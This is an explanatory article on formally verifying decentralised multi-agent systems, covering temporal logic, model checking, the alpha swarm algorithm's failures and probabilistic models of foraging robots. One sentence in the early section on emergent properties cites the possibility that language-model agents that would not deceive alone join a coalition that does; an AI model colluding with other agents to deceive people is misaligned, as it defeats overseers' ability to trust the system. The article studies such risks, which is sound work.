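# Verifying Safety Properties of Decentralised Multi-Agent AI Systems

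## Leaderless systems, emergent properties and what it means to verify them

Formal verification uses mathematics, and usually exhaustive computation, to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip makers and designers of communication protocols have relied on it for decades. Swarm robotics researchers began using it in the early 2000s for groups of robots, which are awkward to verify because they have no leader and nobody directly programs the group's behaviour. The same problem now arises with networks of AI agents built on large language models. Each agent follows its own instructions and reacts to whichever others it meets, but verification has to show that the whole network stays safe.

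A decentralised (or leaderless) system is a group of agents that act on local information, with no member or outside controller directing the whole. An agent is anything, whether a robot or a program, that observes part of its surroundings and acts on what it observes. Engineers write the rule that each agent follows but no plan for the group, so the group's behaviour has to arise from many small interactions between agents.

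The standard example is the robot swarm, a large decentralised group of simple, usually identical robots. A swarm might consist of a few dozen wheeled robots on a laboratory floor, each with a short-range radio. Each robot can count the neighbours within range and has perhaps three behaviours: driving on, avoiding an obstacle, and turning back when too few neighbours are in range. No robot has a map of the swarm, yet the swarm should stay together. Such robots are cheap, and losing a few need not end the mission. However, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues wrote in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012) that it is often hard to predict what the swarm will do from the control program of a single robot.

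A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, calls tools and exchanges messages. Many teams of such agents have a central orchestrator that divides the job among them. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a paper on teams that defend a perimeter, describes a leaderless alternative in which each agent decides from local information and messages its peers directly. This removes a bottleneck and a single point of failure, but it can also reduce performance. The paper cites an earlier comparison in which the leaderless arrangement completed fewer tasks than a central planner.

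Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, built a minimal leaderless network of 24 agents. At each step, two agents were paired at random and each named a letter from a list of ten. Both scores rose if the letters matched and fell if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five encounters and its score, and its instructions never mentioned a wider population. Nothing rewarded agreement across the group, yet with three of the four language models (all now old), the whole group was using one letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also settled on one letter. That shared letter is an emergent property, a property of the whole group that arises from interactions and is hard to predict from one agent's rules.

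### Why safe members can form an unsafe group

The same experiment shows how little a test of one member may reveal about the group. Ashery and colleagues also ran a version with only two letters, in which agents with an empty memory had no significant preference for either. Groups of these agents nevertheless favoured one letter, because of how agents behaved once they had a history. In the case analysed most closely, an agent that had matched its first partner kept its letter about 99% of the time, and an agent that had failed switched about 97% of the time, whichever letter it was. After two failures in a row, however, agents treated the letters differently. They chose the letter M with probability 0.848 after one such history, but chose Q with probability 0.451 after the same history with the letters swapped. An unbiased agent would have given the same probability both times. In a sense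 every agent had the bias all along, but only in memory states that agents reach by interacting with each other, so a test of agents with empty memories would miss it.

A preference between letters is harmless, but the general point matters for safety. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They consider organisations that control all of their own agents, so the causes they list don't involve hostile outsiders. Errors grow as one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Agents tend to agree with each other's answers, so a second opinion is weaker evidence than it seems. Agents built on similar models also share weaknesses, so one bad input can cause many of them to fail at once. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) adds the possibility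 that an agent that would not deceive anyone by itself becomes part of a coalition that does.

Another reason, simpler and unrelated to language models, is that some requirements only make sense for a group. For example, examining one robot, however thoroughly, cannot establish that no two robots occupy the same spot.

### States, runs and properties

Most verification tools work on a mathematical model rather than on the robots themselves. The model consists of a set of states and a set of transitions between them. A state is everything the model records at one moment, such as where each robot is and which way it faces. A transition is a step that the rules allow from one state to another. In *Model Checking*, a paper for their 2007 Turing Award, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis add a labelling that lists the basic facts true in each state, such as "robot 1 has contact", so that requirements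 can refer to them. Any such model is an abstraction, which means it is a simpler stand-in for the real system that deliberately leaves out some detail.

A run is a path through the model, a sequence of states each reached from the last by a transition. By convention, runs are infinite. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a program that stops as repeating its final state for ever, so the same definitions cover programs that stop and programs that don't. The model branches where the rules allow several next steps, for example when either robot might move first, and even a small model can have infinitely many runs. A property is the set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if all its runs are in that set.

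A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, for example that two robots never collide or that two programs never write to the same record at once. If a run violates such a property, it does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Formally, if a run σ is not in the property P, then some finite beginning of σ has no continuation in P, so a finite run is enough to show a violation.

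A liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens, or keeps happening, such as a robot eventually reaching its charger or every request eventually getting an answer. Observing a finite run can reveal a safety violation but never a liveness violation, because every finite run has at least one continuation that satisfies the liveness property. For example, a robot that has not charged for a week may still charge tomorrow.

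Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the barrier stays down until the train has passed" splits into "the barrier does not rise before the train has passed" and "the train eventually passes". Designers need both because, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties. For example, robots that never leave their chargers satisfy the requirement not to collide.

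Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic so that a computer can process them. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or next during a system's runs. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed using it to reason about concurrent programs. "Always" is usually written G (globally), "eventually" F (in the future) and "next" X. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ⇒ mean "not", "and" and "if … then".

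- `G ¬(D1 ∧ D2)` reads: always, it is not the case that agent 1 and agent 2 are both in the doorway.
- `F goal` reads: eventually, the goal holds.
- `G (tool_call ⇒ X verify_output)` reads: always, if the agent calls a tool, then in the next state it verifies the output.

The tool-call formula comes from *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for language-model agents. It is a safety property because a single unverified call violates it permanently. Operators can also be combined, as in `G F connected`, which means that at every moment the robot either has contact or will have it later. The robot may lose contact any number of times, as long as it always regains it. For a swarm, this is often a more sensible requirement than unbroken contact.

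### Model checking two agents at a doorway

In the early 1980s, Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France independently developed model checking, an automatic search of every reachable state of a model to decide whether a temporal-logic formula holds. Before that, verification mostly meant writing proofs by hand, which could take several pages even for a very short program.

Two agents share a doorway wide enough for one. Each agent is in one of three local states: away (A), cleared (C) or in the doorway (D). A cleared agent has looked, found the doorway empty and decided to go. Both agents follow the same rule.

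- From A, an agent may move to C if the other agent is not in D.
- From C, it may move to D.
- From D, it may move back to A.

The agents move one at a time, in any order. Each agent looks careful on its own, because it enters only after finding the doorway empty.

Two agents with three local states each have 3 × 3 = 9 joint states: AA, AC, AD, CA, CC, CD, DA, DC and DD, where CA means that agent 1 is cleared and agent 2 is away. The requirement, `G ¬(D1 ∧ D2)`, forbids only DD. The checker starts from AA and, at each stage, lists the joint states that it can reach in one more move and has not already found.

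| Moves from the start | New joint states |
|---|---|
| 0 | AA |
| 1 | CA, AC |
| 2 | DA, CC, AD |
| 3 | DC, CD |
| 4 | DD |

At the fourth move the search reaches the forbidden state, and the checker stops and returns the path that led there, AA → CA → CC → DC → DD. Agent 1 looks, then agent 2 looks while the doorway is still empty. Agent 1 enters, and then agent 2 enters too, relying on an observation that is now out of date. This path is a counterexample, which is a run, returned by a model checker, on which the required property fails. Clarke remarks that some people use model checkers just for the counterexamples, understandably, since the path shows which rule is faulty.

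Suppose the designer changes that rule so that an agent may move from A to C only if the other agent is away. A new search from AA finds CA and AC, then DA and AD, and then no new states, because DA and AD both lead back to AA. Five of the nine joint states are reachable, and DD is not among them. The search has covered every reachable state, so it shows that the property holds on every run of the model, including infinitely long ones, without listing the runs.

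Liveness is slightly harder to check because the checker has to look for loops. Agent 2 is not guaranteed to get through the doorway eventually (`F D2`). The counterexample is a loop in which agent 1 repeats AA → CA → DA → AA forever while agent 2 stays away. Requiring that each agent gets infinitely many turns does not rule out this loop, because all of agent 2's turns might come while agent 1 is cleared or in the doorway. The repaired pair is safe, but one of the agents may wait outside forever.

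### When the number of agents grows

With a third agent the doorway model has 27 joint states, and with n agents it has 3ⁿ. Ten agents have 59,049 joint states, twenty have about 3.5 billion, and forty have about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. This exponential growth in the number of joint states as agents or variables are added is called state-space explosion. Clarke and colleagues note that n processes with m states each may have mⁿ joint states. The number of states also grows exponentially with the amount of stored data. *State explosion* (Tripakis, 2019) compares ten one-bit memory cells, whose 1,024 states are easy for any modern checker to handle, with the innermost cache of a single processor core, whose number of states is 2 to the power of roughly half a million.

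The search takes little computation per state. For CTL, a common temporal logic, the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the state graph and the length of the formula. The problem is that the graph quickly becomes too large. Emerson suggested around 2008 that plain state-by-state search may be adequate for systems with a million states. The doorway model passes that mark with its thirteenth agent. Computers have improved since, but a thousandfold gain in capacity allows only six more agents. Robots also have far more than three local states each. Dixon and colleagues got eight million joint states from three robots on a five-by-five grid.

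Results from complexity theory show that no method avoids state explosion in the worst case, so much of the research on model checking has gone into special cases where it can be avoided. Some tools encode huge sets of states compactly instead of storing them one by one. Other methods use the fact that swapping two identical agents often changes nothing that the requirement mentions. For some families of identical processes, checking a requirement at one fixed size shows whether it holds at all sizes. Coarser abstraction is always available, and is both the most common remedy and the one that needs the most care.

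### Sampled runs, covered runs and what the model leaves out

Swarm engineers have more often tested their systems by building or simulating the robots and watching what they do. Each trial follows only one run, so a fault stays hidden if no trial produces the situation that triggers it. Suppose the doorway agents, under their original rule, normally step through immediately after looking, so the fatal overlap occurs in one trial out of a million. Ten thousand simulated trials would then have a 99% chance of missing it. A model checker finds it four moves from the start, because it searches paths regardless of how likely they are. For the same reason, a plain model checker cannot be used to show that a fault is rare, which requires a probabilistic model. Simulation can handle larger and more realistic systems, with dozens of robots in continuous space, while exhaustive search may manage only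 two or three on a grid.

A check that covers every run of a model may still miss runs of the system. The doorway model assumes that one agent moves at a time. If both agents can look at the same instant, the repaired rule fails immediately, going from AA → CC → DD, even though only the timing assumption has changed. Dixon and colleagues found this effect with a real swarm algorithm, where the verdict for two robots depended on whether the model had them move together or in turns.

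If a model allows every run of the real system and some extra ones, a safety property that holds in the model also holds in the real system, but a failed check may be a false alarm, with a counterexample that the real system cannot produce. If the model lacks some of the real runs, a pass may be worthless, and the checker's output will not show this. For this reason, Dixon and colleagues recommend repeated checking. When a check fails, the designer works through the counterexample by hand and decides whether to fix the algorithm or the model. When a check passes, the designer makes the model more realistic and runs it again. The process ends when the model is close enough to the physical situation to be convincing, which a person has to judge.

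The formula can also be wrong. Dantas and colleagues warn that if a formula doesn't capture the intended meaning, a checker can report no violation for an unsafe plan. For instance, a formula that covers only agents 1 and 2 doesn't rule out a third agent joining either of them in the doorway. Verification also guarantees nothing about what the model omits, such as a sensor that reports an empty doorway when someone is standing in it, or a robot that skids on the threshold. Anyone relying on the result has to rule those out by other means.

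## Keeping a robot swarm together: model checking the alpha algorithm

To verify a swarm, someone first has to specify what each robot does and what the group should achieve, precisely enough for a computer to process. Swarm developers have usually started instead by programming individual robots and then combining them into a swarm that shows certain behaviours, a bottom-up practice described in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey of the field.

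In the early 2000s, NASA was considering the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS), a mission to explore the asteroid belt with about 1,000 spacecraft weighing roughly a kilogram each. The craft would be out of contact with Earth for long periods and could send little data, so engineers would struggle to notice bad behaviour after launch, let alone correct it. NASA therefore had a reason to want stronger assurance before launch. About 80% of the craft would be workers with one instrument each. Leaders would choose the asteroids and direct the workers, and messengers would relay data, so the swarm was not strictly leaderless.

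*Properties of a Formal Method for Prediction of Emergent Behaviors* (Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues, 2004) describes parts of a leader craft in four formal notations to see which would suit a swarm. CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes) describes programs by the messages they exchange. It is good at exposing errors that occur only when messages arrive in certain orders, but it cannot express algorithms or data handling. X-machines have a memory that could hold the mission's changing goals, but they give little help in predicting what several craft will do together. Unity Logic supports proofs of correctness but cannot express why a craft would choose one action over another.

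The fourth notation, WSCCS, attaches a frequency and a priority to every action, so it yields probabilities. For example, a leader that is communicating has a 12.5% chance of sending a message to a worker next. Rouff and colleagues thought WSCCS was the most promising notation for emergent behaviour, but no effective tools existed for working out the behaviour of more than two agents, and a method for ANTS would have to handle 1,000. They recommended blending the notations, but as Dixon and colleagues later remarked, this line of work did not extend to full verification experiments.

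Winfield, Sa and colleagues (2005), in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, studied a much smaller system, a laboratory swarm whose robots all run one short algorithm. They also used a single language, temporal logic, to describe both the robots and the group. Their method was to write each robot's rules as a formula, join these with "and" to get a formula for the swarm, write the desired group behaviour as another formula, and then try to prove that the swarm formula implies the behaviour formula.

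They wrote down two candidate group behaviours. The first was that moments when every robot has another within radio range keep recurring. The second was that, from some moment on, every robot always has at least k others in range. They noticed that even the second would allow the swarm to break into separate groups of k + 1. To use an automatic theorem prover, they had to assume a finite grid and a fixed number of robots. They reported that such proofs were possible, though slow, but did not say whether either behaviour held, which was later determined by model checking.

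### The rules of the alpha algorithm

Julien Nembrini developed the alpha algorithm at the University of the West of England in Bristol to keep a swarm of wheeled robots together in open space. Each robot has a radio with limited range and a collision sensor with a shorter range. It can identify which robots answer its radio calls, but it has no information about its own position or any other robot's.

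1. By default, the robot drives straight ahead.
2. At regular intervals it broadcasts a call and counts the robots that answer. These are its neighbours.
3. If the number of neighbours falls below a threshold, α, the robot turns through 180° to head back to the swarm.
4. When the number rises again, the robot turns to a random heading and drives on. Without this turn the swarm would collapse in on itself.
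5. If the collision sensor detects something, the robot steers away from it.

Nembrini and Winfield, in *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots*, explain the reason for the threshold. Two robots that both turn back whenever they lose each other behave as if an elastic band joined them. In a larger group, if every robot reacts to every lost link, the robots clump together because each one is in effect trying to stay in touch with all the others. The threshold, α, lets a robot ignore a loss as long as it has enough neighbours left. A higher α gives a smaller, denser swarm. Typical simulations had 40 robots and an α of 5, 10 or 15.

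### A finite model of the swarm

Real robots drive through continuous space at any angle, which gives infinitely many states. Dixon and colleagues therefore model them on a square grid with at most one robot in each square. A robot faces north, south, east or west and moves one square at a time. The grid wraps around, so a robot that drives off the northern edge reappears at the southern one. This allows a finite model to include a robot that drives north forever. The robots start in contact and may face any direction.

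Each robot is in one of two motion modes, forward or coherence (heading back to the swarm). Its mode and whether it has contact determine its next step.

| Mode | Contact? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Yes | Move ahead |
| Forward | No | Turn 180°, move, switch to coherence |
| Coherence | No | Move ahead |
| Coherence | Yes | Turn 90° left or right, move, switch to forward |

If another robot occupies the square ahead, the robot sidesteps, or backs up if it can't, and keeps its heading. The radio reaches one square in every direction and α is 1, so a robot has contact if another robot is in any of the eight squares around it.

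The model assumes that robots receive every message sent within range and none from beyond it, that they all move the same distance in each step, and that they never break down. Nembrini and Winfield's own simulations were less idealised, with up to 10% of messages lost and errors of up to 10% in distances and turns.

Dixon and colleagues checked whether each robot is connected infinitely often. For two robots, this property is written `G F connected1 ∧ G F connected2`. It is a liveness property. A robot may lose contact for any finite time as long as it always reconnects eventually, so no finite observation can show a violation. A model checker can still refute the property by finding a loop in which some robot stays out of contact throughout, since the robots could repeat that loop forever.

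Nembrini and Winfield had used a different standard in their simulations, calling a swarm coherent if no break in its radio network lasted longer than a fixed time. That is a safety property, so an observer can see it fail during a simulation. It also applies to the whole network, whereas the formula only requires each robot to have another nearby. With four robots and α = 1, the swarm could split into two pairs that never meet again and still satisfy the formula. Dixon, in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* (2015), a set of slides looking back on the study, concedes that the property "isn't exactly what we need". With two or three robots the difference doesn't matter, because any split leaves a robot alone.

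### Four ways to move at the same time

Dixon and colleagues checked the model with NuSMV, an open-source model checker. They tried four options for the order in which the robots move.

- **Fair asynchrony:** one robot may take any number of steps while another waits, as long as every robot moves infinitely often.
- **Non-strict turn-taking:** each robot moves once per round, but the order may change from round to round, so a robot that goes last in one round and first in the next moves twice running.
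- **Strict turn-taking:** the robots move one at a time in a fixed order.
- **Synchrony:** all robots move at once.

They checked two robots on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, and three robots on 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 grids. The result was the same on all of these grids.

| Timing | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fair asynchrony | False | False |
| Non-strict turn-taking | False | False |
| Strict turn-taking | False | False |
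| Synchrony | True | False |

The two-robot counterexample for strict turn-taking shows how timing alone can separate a pair. After an opening sidestep, both robots are driving north in neighbouring columns, with robot 2 one row ahead. Robot 2 then moves, which puts it two rows ahead and out of range. Robot 1 detects no neighbour, turns round and moves south. Robot 2 does the same on its next turn. Both now drive south at equal speed, at least two rows apart with robot 1 in front, and neither will turn again until it regains contact. If they had moved at the same time, robot 2 would have stayed one row ahead and neither would have lost contact.

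When the robots move synchronously, a pair with the same heading keeps moving together forever. A pair with different headings separates, turns back, meets, makes random turns and starts again. Dixon and colleagues recognised this movement from experiments with the real robots.

### How three robots lose one of their number

With three robots, the property fails even when the robots run synchronously. In the counterexample for the 5 × 5 grid, robots 1 and 2 start by moving north, one behind the other, while robot 3 starts beside robot 1 and moves south. Each pair of numbers gives a column and a row, both counted from 0, and row numbers increase northwards.

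| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0), north | (0,1), north | (1,0), south |
| 1 | (0,1), north | (0,2), north | (1,4), south, contact lost |
| 2 | (0,2), north | (0,3), north | (1,0), north, in coherence mode |
| 3 | (0,3), north | (0,4), north | (1,1), north, in coherence mode |
| 7 | (0,2), north | (0,3), north | (1,0), north, in coherence mode |

At step 1, robot 3 has wrapped around to the top row and is two rows away from both of the others, so it turns back, as its rule requires. Robots 1 and 2 are still connected to each other, which is enough when α is 1, so they keep driving. Robot 3 follows two rows behind at the same speed. Step 7 is identical to step 2, so the chase can go on for ever. Nembrini and Winfield had warned that, with identical robots, the result can be "an endless pursuit" if only one side reacts to a lost link.

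Dixon and colleagues identify the fault as a known weakness of the algorithm, the bridge or cut-vertex problem. A bridge is a link whose loss splits a network, and a cut-vertex is a member whose removal does so. A robot that counts its neighbours can't detect whether a link it has just lost was a bridge. If it still has enough neighbours, it drives on, even if the loss has split the swarm.

The trace differs slightly from the textbook case because robot 3 starts within range of both other robots and loses both links in a single step. This happens because the grid is coarse. Two robots driving apart separate by two squares per step, but the radio reaches only one square. With shorter steps, robot 2 would drop out of range first, and robot 3 would briefly be connected only through its link to robot 1, which would then be a bridge. The underlying fault is the same in both versions, because the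 robots that are still connected to another robot do not turn back.

Dixon and colleagues also tried settings that might make it easier for the swarm to stay together. They first doubled the radio range to two squares, still under synchrony. Two robots passed on every grid from 6 × 6 to 10 × 10, but three robots failed on every grid they tried. They also raised α to 2, so that each of the three robots had to keep both of the others in range. This still failed on all grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, even though all three robots now react when one drifts off, which should prevent the one-sided chase. In the counterexample, all three robots end up moving north in coherence mode, with two close together and the third two rows away, and no rule ever makes any of them turn.

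Nembrini had already designed a successor, the beta algorithm, to deal with the problem. Under beta, robots also exchange lists of their neighbours. A robot that loses a link checks how many of its remaining neighbours can still reach the lost robot, and turns back if there are too few. In the three-robot trace, robot 1 would find that robot 2 has also lost robot 3, and would turn back. The question of whether beta can be verified belongs with the methods that handle swarms of any size.

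A wrap-around grid could produce faults of its own or hide real ones. On a 4 × 4 grid, the three robots in the table would never lose contact, because robot 3, driving south, would keep meeting the others as they came round from the other side. Dixon and colleagues therefore used only grids of 5 × 5 or larger. They also proved that if a failing run under synchrony would leave every robot's contacts unchanged when the robots repeated the same moves on an infinite grid, then the same failure exists on every larger grid. The failing runs they present meet this condition, so a counterexample on a 5 × 5 grid shows that the algorithm can fail in the same way on any larger one.

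As a further check, they simulated robots that were not confined to a small grid, starting from the settings of the synchronous counterexamples. For each counterexample, they found a run that failed in the same way.

### Choosing the timing model

Dixon and colleagues first tried fair asynchrony, which seemed the natural choice because robots have no common clock and their motors and wheels differ slightly. After seeing the counterexamples, they came to favour synchrony. Under fair asynchrony, one robot can take hundreds of steps while another stands still, which doesn't happen in the laboratory. Even under strict turn-taking, a robot has to wait for all the others before it can react to a lost link. The real robots move at almost the same speed and, according to Dixon and colleagues, check their contacts several times per movement step. Two robots that lose each other therefore react at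 nearly the same moment, as if they were synchronised.

This is a reasonable physical argument, but Dixon and colleagues made it after seeing the results, and it changed the result for two robots from "false" to "true". The method of repeated checking they recommend allows this kind of revision, and here they decided that the fault lay in the model. Someone who wanted the algorithm to pass could keep adjusting the model until it did.

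Timing also may not be the whole explanation. Nembrini and Winfield took care to avoid synchrony in their simulations by updating the robots in a random order that changed at every time step and resetting their internal clocks at random. In their account, two robots that lose their link must both react within a short time of each other, though not necessarily at the same moment. The outcome seems to depend on whether a robot can drive out of reach before its partner reacts. In the grid model it easily can, because one step is as long as the radio range. In the real design, a step is shorter than the range of the collision sensor, which is shorter than that of the radio. Dixon's slides list these proportions among the topics still to investigate, and note that state-space explosion would make this difficult. Until somebody investigates them, the two-robot failures under turn-taking could come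 from the timing, the coarse steps or, most likely, the combination.

Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) made the opposite choice in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, leaving synchrony out because it would let two robots swap squares, which physical robots can't do. They also wrote their own model of the alpha algorithm, with an explicit mechanism for avoiding collisions. For two robots on a 5 × 5 grid under strict turn-taking, their model gave "true" where the earlier one had given "false". They thought their results were closer to the algorithm's intention, but said more work was needed to find out whether either model was wrong.

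The positive result for two robots depends on the timing assumption and on details of how the modeller turns a few sentences of English into rules on a grid. In practice, one robot always lags slightly behind another. Perfect synchrony excludes such runs, so even a correct "true" under synchrony doesn't cover what will actually happen. The negative result depends much less on these modelling choices. Three robots on a 5 × 5 grid fail under all four timing models that Dixon and colleagues tried, and also in Antuña and colleagues' model.

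### Why the study stopped at three robots

The number of states explains why nobody checked a swarm of realistic size this way. On an n × n grid, a robot can be in n × n squares, with 4 headings and 2 modes. Whether it has contact follows from the positions, so this adds nothing. With r robots, the number of joint states is

(n × n × 4 × 2)ʳ

On a 5 × 5 grid, each robot has 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 states.

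| Robots | Joint states on a 5 × 5 grid |
|---|---|
| 2 | 200² = 40,000 |
| 3 | 200³ = 8,000,000 |
| 10 | 200¹⁰ ≈ 10²³ |
| 40 | 200⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁹² |

A computer that visited a billion states per second would need about three million years to visit every state of a ten-robot swarm, and a typical simulated swarm has forty robots. Dixon and colleagues used NuSMV, which stores sets of states compactly, but some of their three-robot checks still took several hours on a desktop computer.

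Enlarging the grid adds fewer states than adding another robot, but the increase is still substantial. On an 8 × 8 grid each robot has 512 states, so three robots together have 512³ = 134,217,728 (the 2012 paper misprints the last two digits). Turn-taking adds variables that record whose turn it is. For three robots, non-strict turn-taking multiplies the total by 21, which gives 168 million states on the 5 × 5 grid and more than a billion on the 7 × 7.

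These are upper limits, because many joint states never occur. Antuña and colleagues found that under strict turn-taking only about 1.1 million of the 403 million states for three robots on an 8 × 8 grid are reachable. They cut the number further by exploiting symmetry. Shifting the whole swarm or turning it through 90° changes nothing relevant, so they fixed one robot's position and heading and described the others relative to it. On a 6 × 6 grid with three robots, this reduced the checking time from almost ten hours to seven minutes, and it let them check grids up to 16 × 16. But the method removes only one robot's position and heading, however many robots there are. With four robots the full check still took too long, although they found a counterexample by restricting the starting positions.

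### Are three robots a swarm?

Dixon and colleagues ask whether their simplifications go beyond the bounds within which the algorithm should be expected to work, since it is designed for dozens of robots and three may be too few to judge it by. They argue that small groups probe the lower limit of swarm size and are "much more demanding of the algorithm" than large swarms with a high α. This argument has some merit, because a robot with an α of 10 turns back while it still has nine neighbours, whereas a robot with an α of 1 turns back only when it is already alone.

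For the alpha algorithm, though, large swarms don't seem to be easier to keep together. In Nembrini and Winfield's simulations, the network stayed connected in 85% of runs with 20 robots but only 66% of runs with 60. They attribute this to bridges and cut-vertices, which are more likely to appear in larger networks. Winfield, Liu and colleagues also call the algorithm's inability to stop a swarm from splitting a serious limitation in *Modelling a Wireless Connected Swarm of Mobile Robots* (2008).

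The three-robot counterexample also extends to larger swarms. On a large enough grid, any number of extra robots could line up in front of robot 2 and drive north with it, and robot 3 would still trail behind alone. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, used a method that covers all swarm sizes at once to prove that, on a 5 × 5 grid with synchronous movement and no collision avoidance, the connectedness property fails for every swarm of more than two robots.

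The reply applies only to failures, however. A fault in a group of three robots is a good reason to suspect one in a group of thirty, but a pass for a small group is very little evidence that a larger one would pass. Under synchrony, the alpha algorithm passed every test with two robots but failed with three.

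## Foraging robots: probabilities, and counting robots instead of tracking them

The counterexamples to the alpha algorithm prove that a robot can get lost, but they don't show how often this would happen. For many swarms the frequency matters more. A foraging robot will sometimes return with nothing even if the design is sound, and the designer is more interested in how likely the whole swarm is to run out of energy. Calculating that likelihood requires a probabilistic model that can represent far more than three robots.

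Researchers in Bristol and Liverpool worked on both problems using foraging, in which robots search for objects and carry them back to a nest. Winfield's *Foraging Robots* calls it a benchmark problem for multi-robot systems because it represents tasks such as harvesting, cleaning and clearing landmines. In *A Macroscopic Probabilistic Model of Adaptive Foraging in Swarm Robotics Systems*, Liu, Winfield and Sa studied robots that collect "food" in an arena where more food keeps growing. The swarm gains energy from each item brought back to the nest and uses some up every second it is active.

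Resting uses much less energy than searching, so keeping some robots at home can leave the swarm with more energy, especially as robots that search at the same time get in each other's way. In simulations of eight robots over 20,000 seconds, the swarm's final energy peaked at one particular resting time. The robots can also balance resting and searching without a leader. Winfield (2015), in *From robot swarms to ethical robots*, lists the rules: a robot that brings food home shortens its rests, a robot that bumps into another shortens its searches, and robots in the nest become readier to go out when they learn of a success.

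The robot's program has nine states. Liu and colleagues merged them into five main modes, leaving aside the extra modes for avoiding collisions.

| Mode | What the robot does | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Looks for food | Grabbing if it finds some, homing if time runs out |
| Grabbing | Moves to the food and picks it up | Depositing, or searching if it loses the food, or homing if time runs out |
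| Depositing | Carries the food to the nest | Resting |
| Homing | Returns without food | Resting |
| Resting | Waits in the nest | Searching when the rest is over |

### Proving that food keeps arriving

The first attempt to verify this swarm used no probabilities. In *Deductive verification of simple foraging robotic behaviours* (2009), Behdenna, Dixon and Fisher wrote the nine-state program as temporal-logic formulas and gave them to an automatic theorem prover. One formula, for example, requires a robot that has finished resting to leave the nest at the next moment. To prove a property, the prover adds its negation to the formulas that describe the robots and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, no run can violate the property.

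Behdenna and colleagues replaced chance with the assumption that a searching robot will, on this trip or a later one, find food before its time runs out. The prover then took less than a tenth of a second to show that a robot delivers food infinitely often. But this result depends heavily on the assumption. When they dropped similar assumptions from another version of the model, the prover showed that a robot could keep returning to the nest forever without bringing anything. The assumption is reasonable if every search has some fixed chance of success, because endless failure then has probability zero. But it doesn't limit how long a robot may take to find food, so a swarm could satisfy the property and still run out of energy.

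The proofs also became slow even for small systems. Two robots and three items of food have at most 5,184 joint states, but some of those proofs took more than ten minutes. One of the smaller models did show that if food reappears in the arena as soon as a robot delivers it, a robot may keep fetching the same item forever while another lies untouched.

Behdenna and colleagues avoided fixing the number of robots by using first-order temporal logic, in which a formula can refer to "every robot X" instead of naming each robot. A single set of formulas then covers a swarm of any size. When they ignored the number of food items, the prover took under a second to show that no robot permanently stops delivering food, again assuming that food turns up.

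No program can decide every question in full first-order temporal logic, so Behdenna and colleagues used a restricted fragment in which a statement about the future may refer to at most one unspecified object. This rules out "if robot Y is holding item X and has not deposited it, Y will still be holding X at the next moment", because it refers to two such objects. The formulas could therefore cover any number of robots, but each item of food needed its own formulas.

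With two items, the prover refuted undesirable behaviours in about a second, but it ran past the ten-minute limit on every behaviour that Behdenna and colleagues expected to be possible. They attribute this to the size of the search, since the prover may find a contradiction early but must search everything to rule one out. The timeouts also mean that, for the two-item model, the prover never confirmed that at least one run satisfies all the formulas describing the robots. This check is the usual protection against formulas that contradict each other, from which every property would follow.

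### Markov chains and how to calculate a probability

A Markov chain is a model in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state. A foraging robot doesn't quite fit if its state is just its mode, because a robot that has searched for 49 of its 50 seconds is closer to giving up than one that has just set out. The modeller can make the time spent in each mode part of the state, or replace each time limit with a small chance of giving up at every step. The second option gives a chain small enough to solve by hand. Here are some invented probabilities for one trip, which ends when the robot starts depositing or homing.

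| From | To searching | To grabbing | To depositing | To homing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Grabbing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Requirements for such a model need a logic that can express probabilities. PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) adds an operator P to the usual temporal ones. The formula `P≥0.7 [F depositing]` means that, with probability at least 0.7, the robot eventually reaches the depositing mode. Replacing `P≥0.7` with `P=?` turns the formula into a query for the probability itself.

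Let s be the probability that a searching robot ends the trip with food, and g the same for a grabbing robot. Each depends on what may happen in the next step:

- s = 0.6s + 0.3g
- g = 0.8 + 0.1s + 0.1g

In the first equation, the robot can keep searching, in which case its chances stay the same, or find food, in which case it has the chances of a grabbing robot. It can also give up, which adds nothing to the probability. The equation simplifies to s = 0.75g. Substituting this into the second equation gives g = 32/33 (about 0.97) and s = 8/11 (about 0.73), so the formula holds for a robot that starts out searching.

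Probabilistic model checking does this calculation on a larger scale. It computes the exact probability that a property holds in a probabilistic model such as a Markov chain. Each state has one equation, so a large model has millions. A checker such as PRISM, the tool used for the foraging swarm, typically solves them by repeated substitution. In the example, it starts with s = 0 and g = 0, calculates the right-hand sides, puts the results back in and repeats until the numbers settle. Over the first four rounds, s takes the values 0, 0.24, 0.408 and 0.518, and it climbs towards 0.727. After n rounds, s is the probability of success within n steps.

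The calculation weights every run by its likelihood. A one-in-a-million fault, like the one imagined earlier for the doorway agents, would therefore show up as a probability of one in a million, but a set of simulations would probably miss it.

### Counting the robots in each mode

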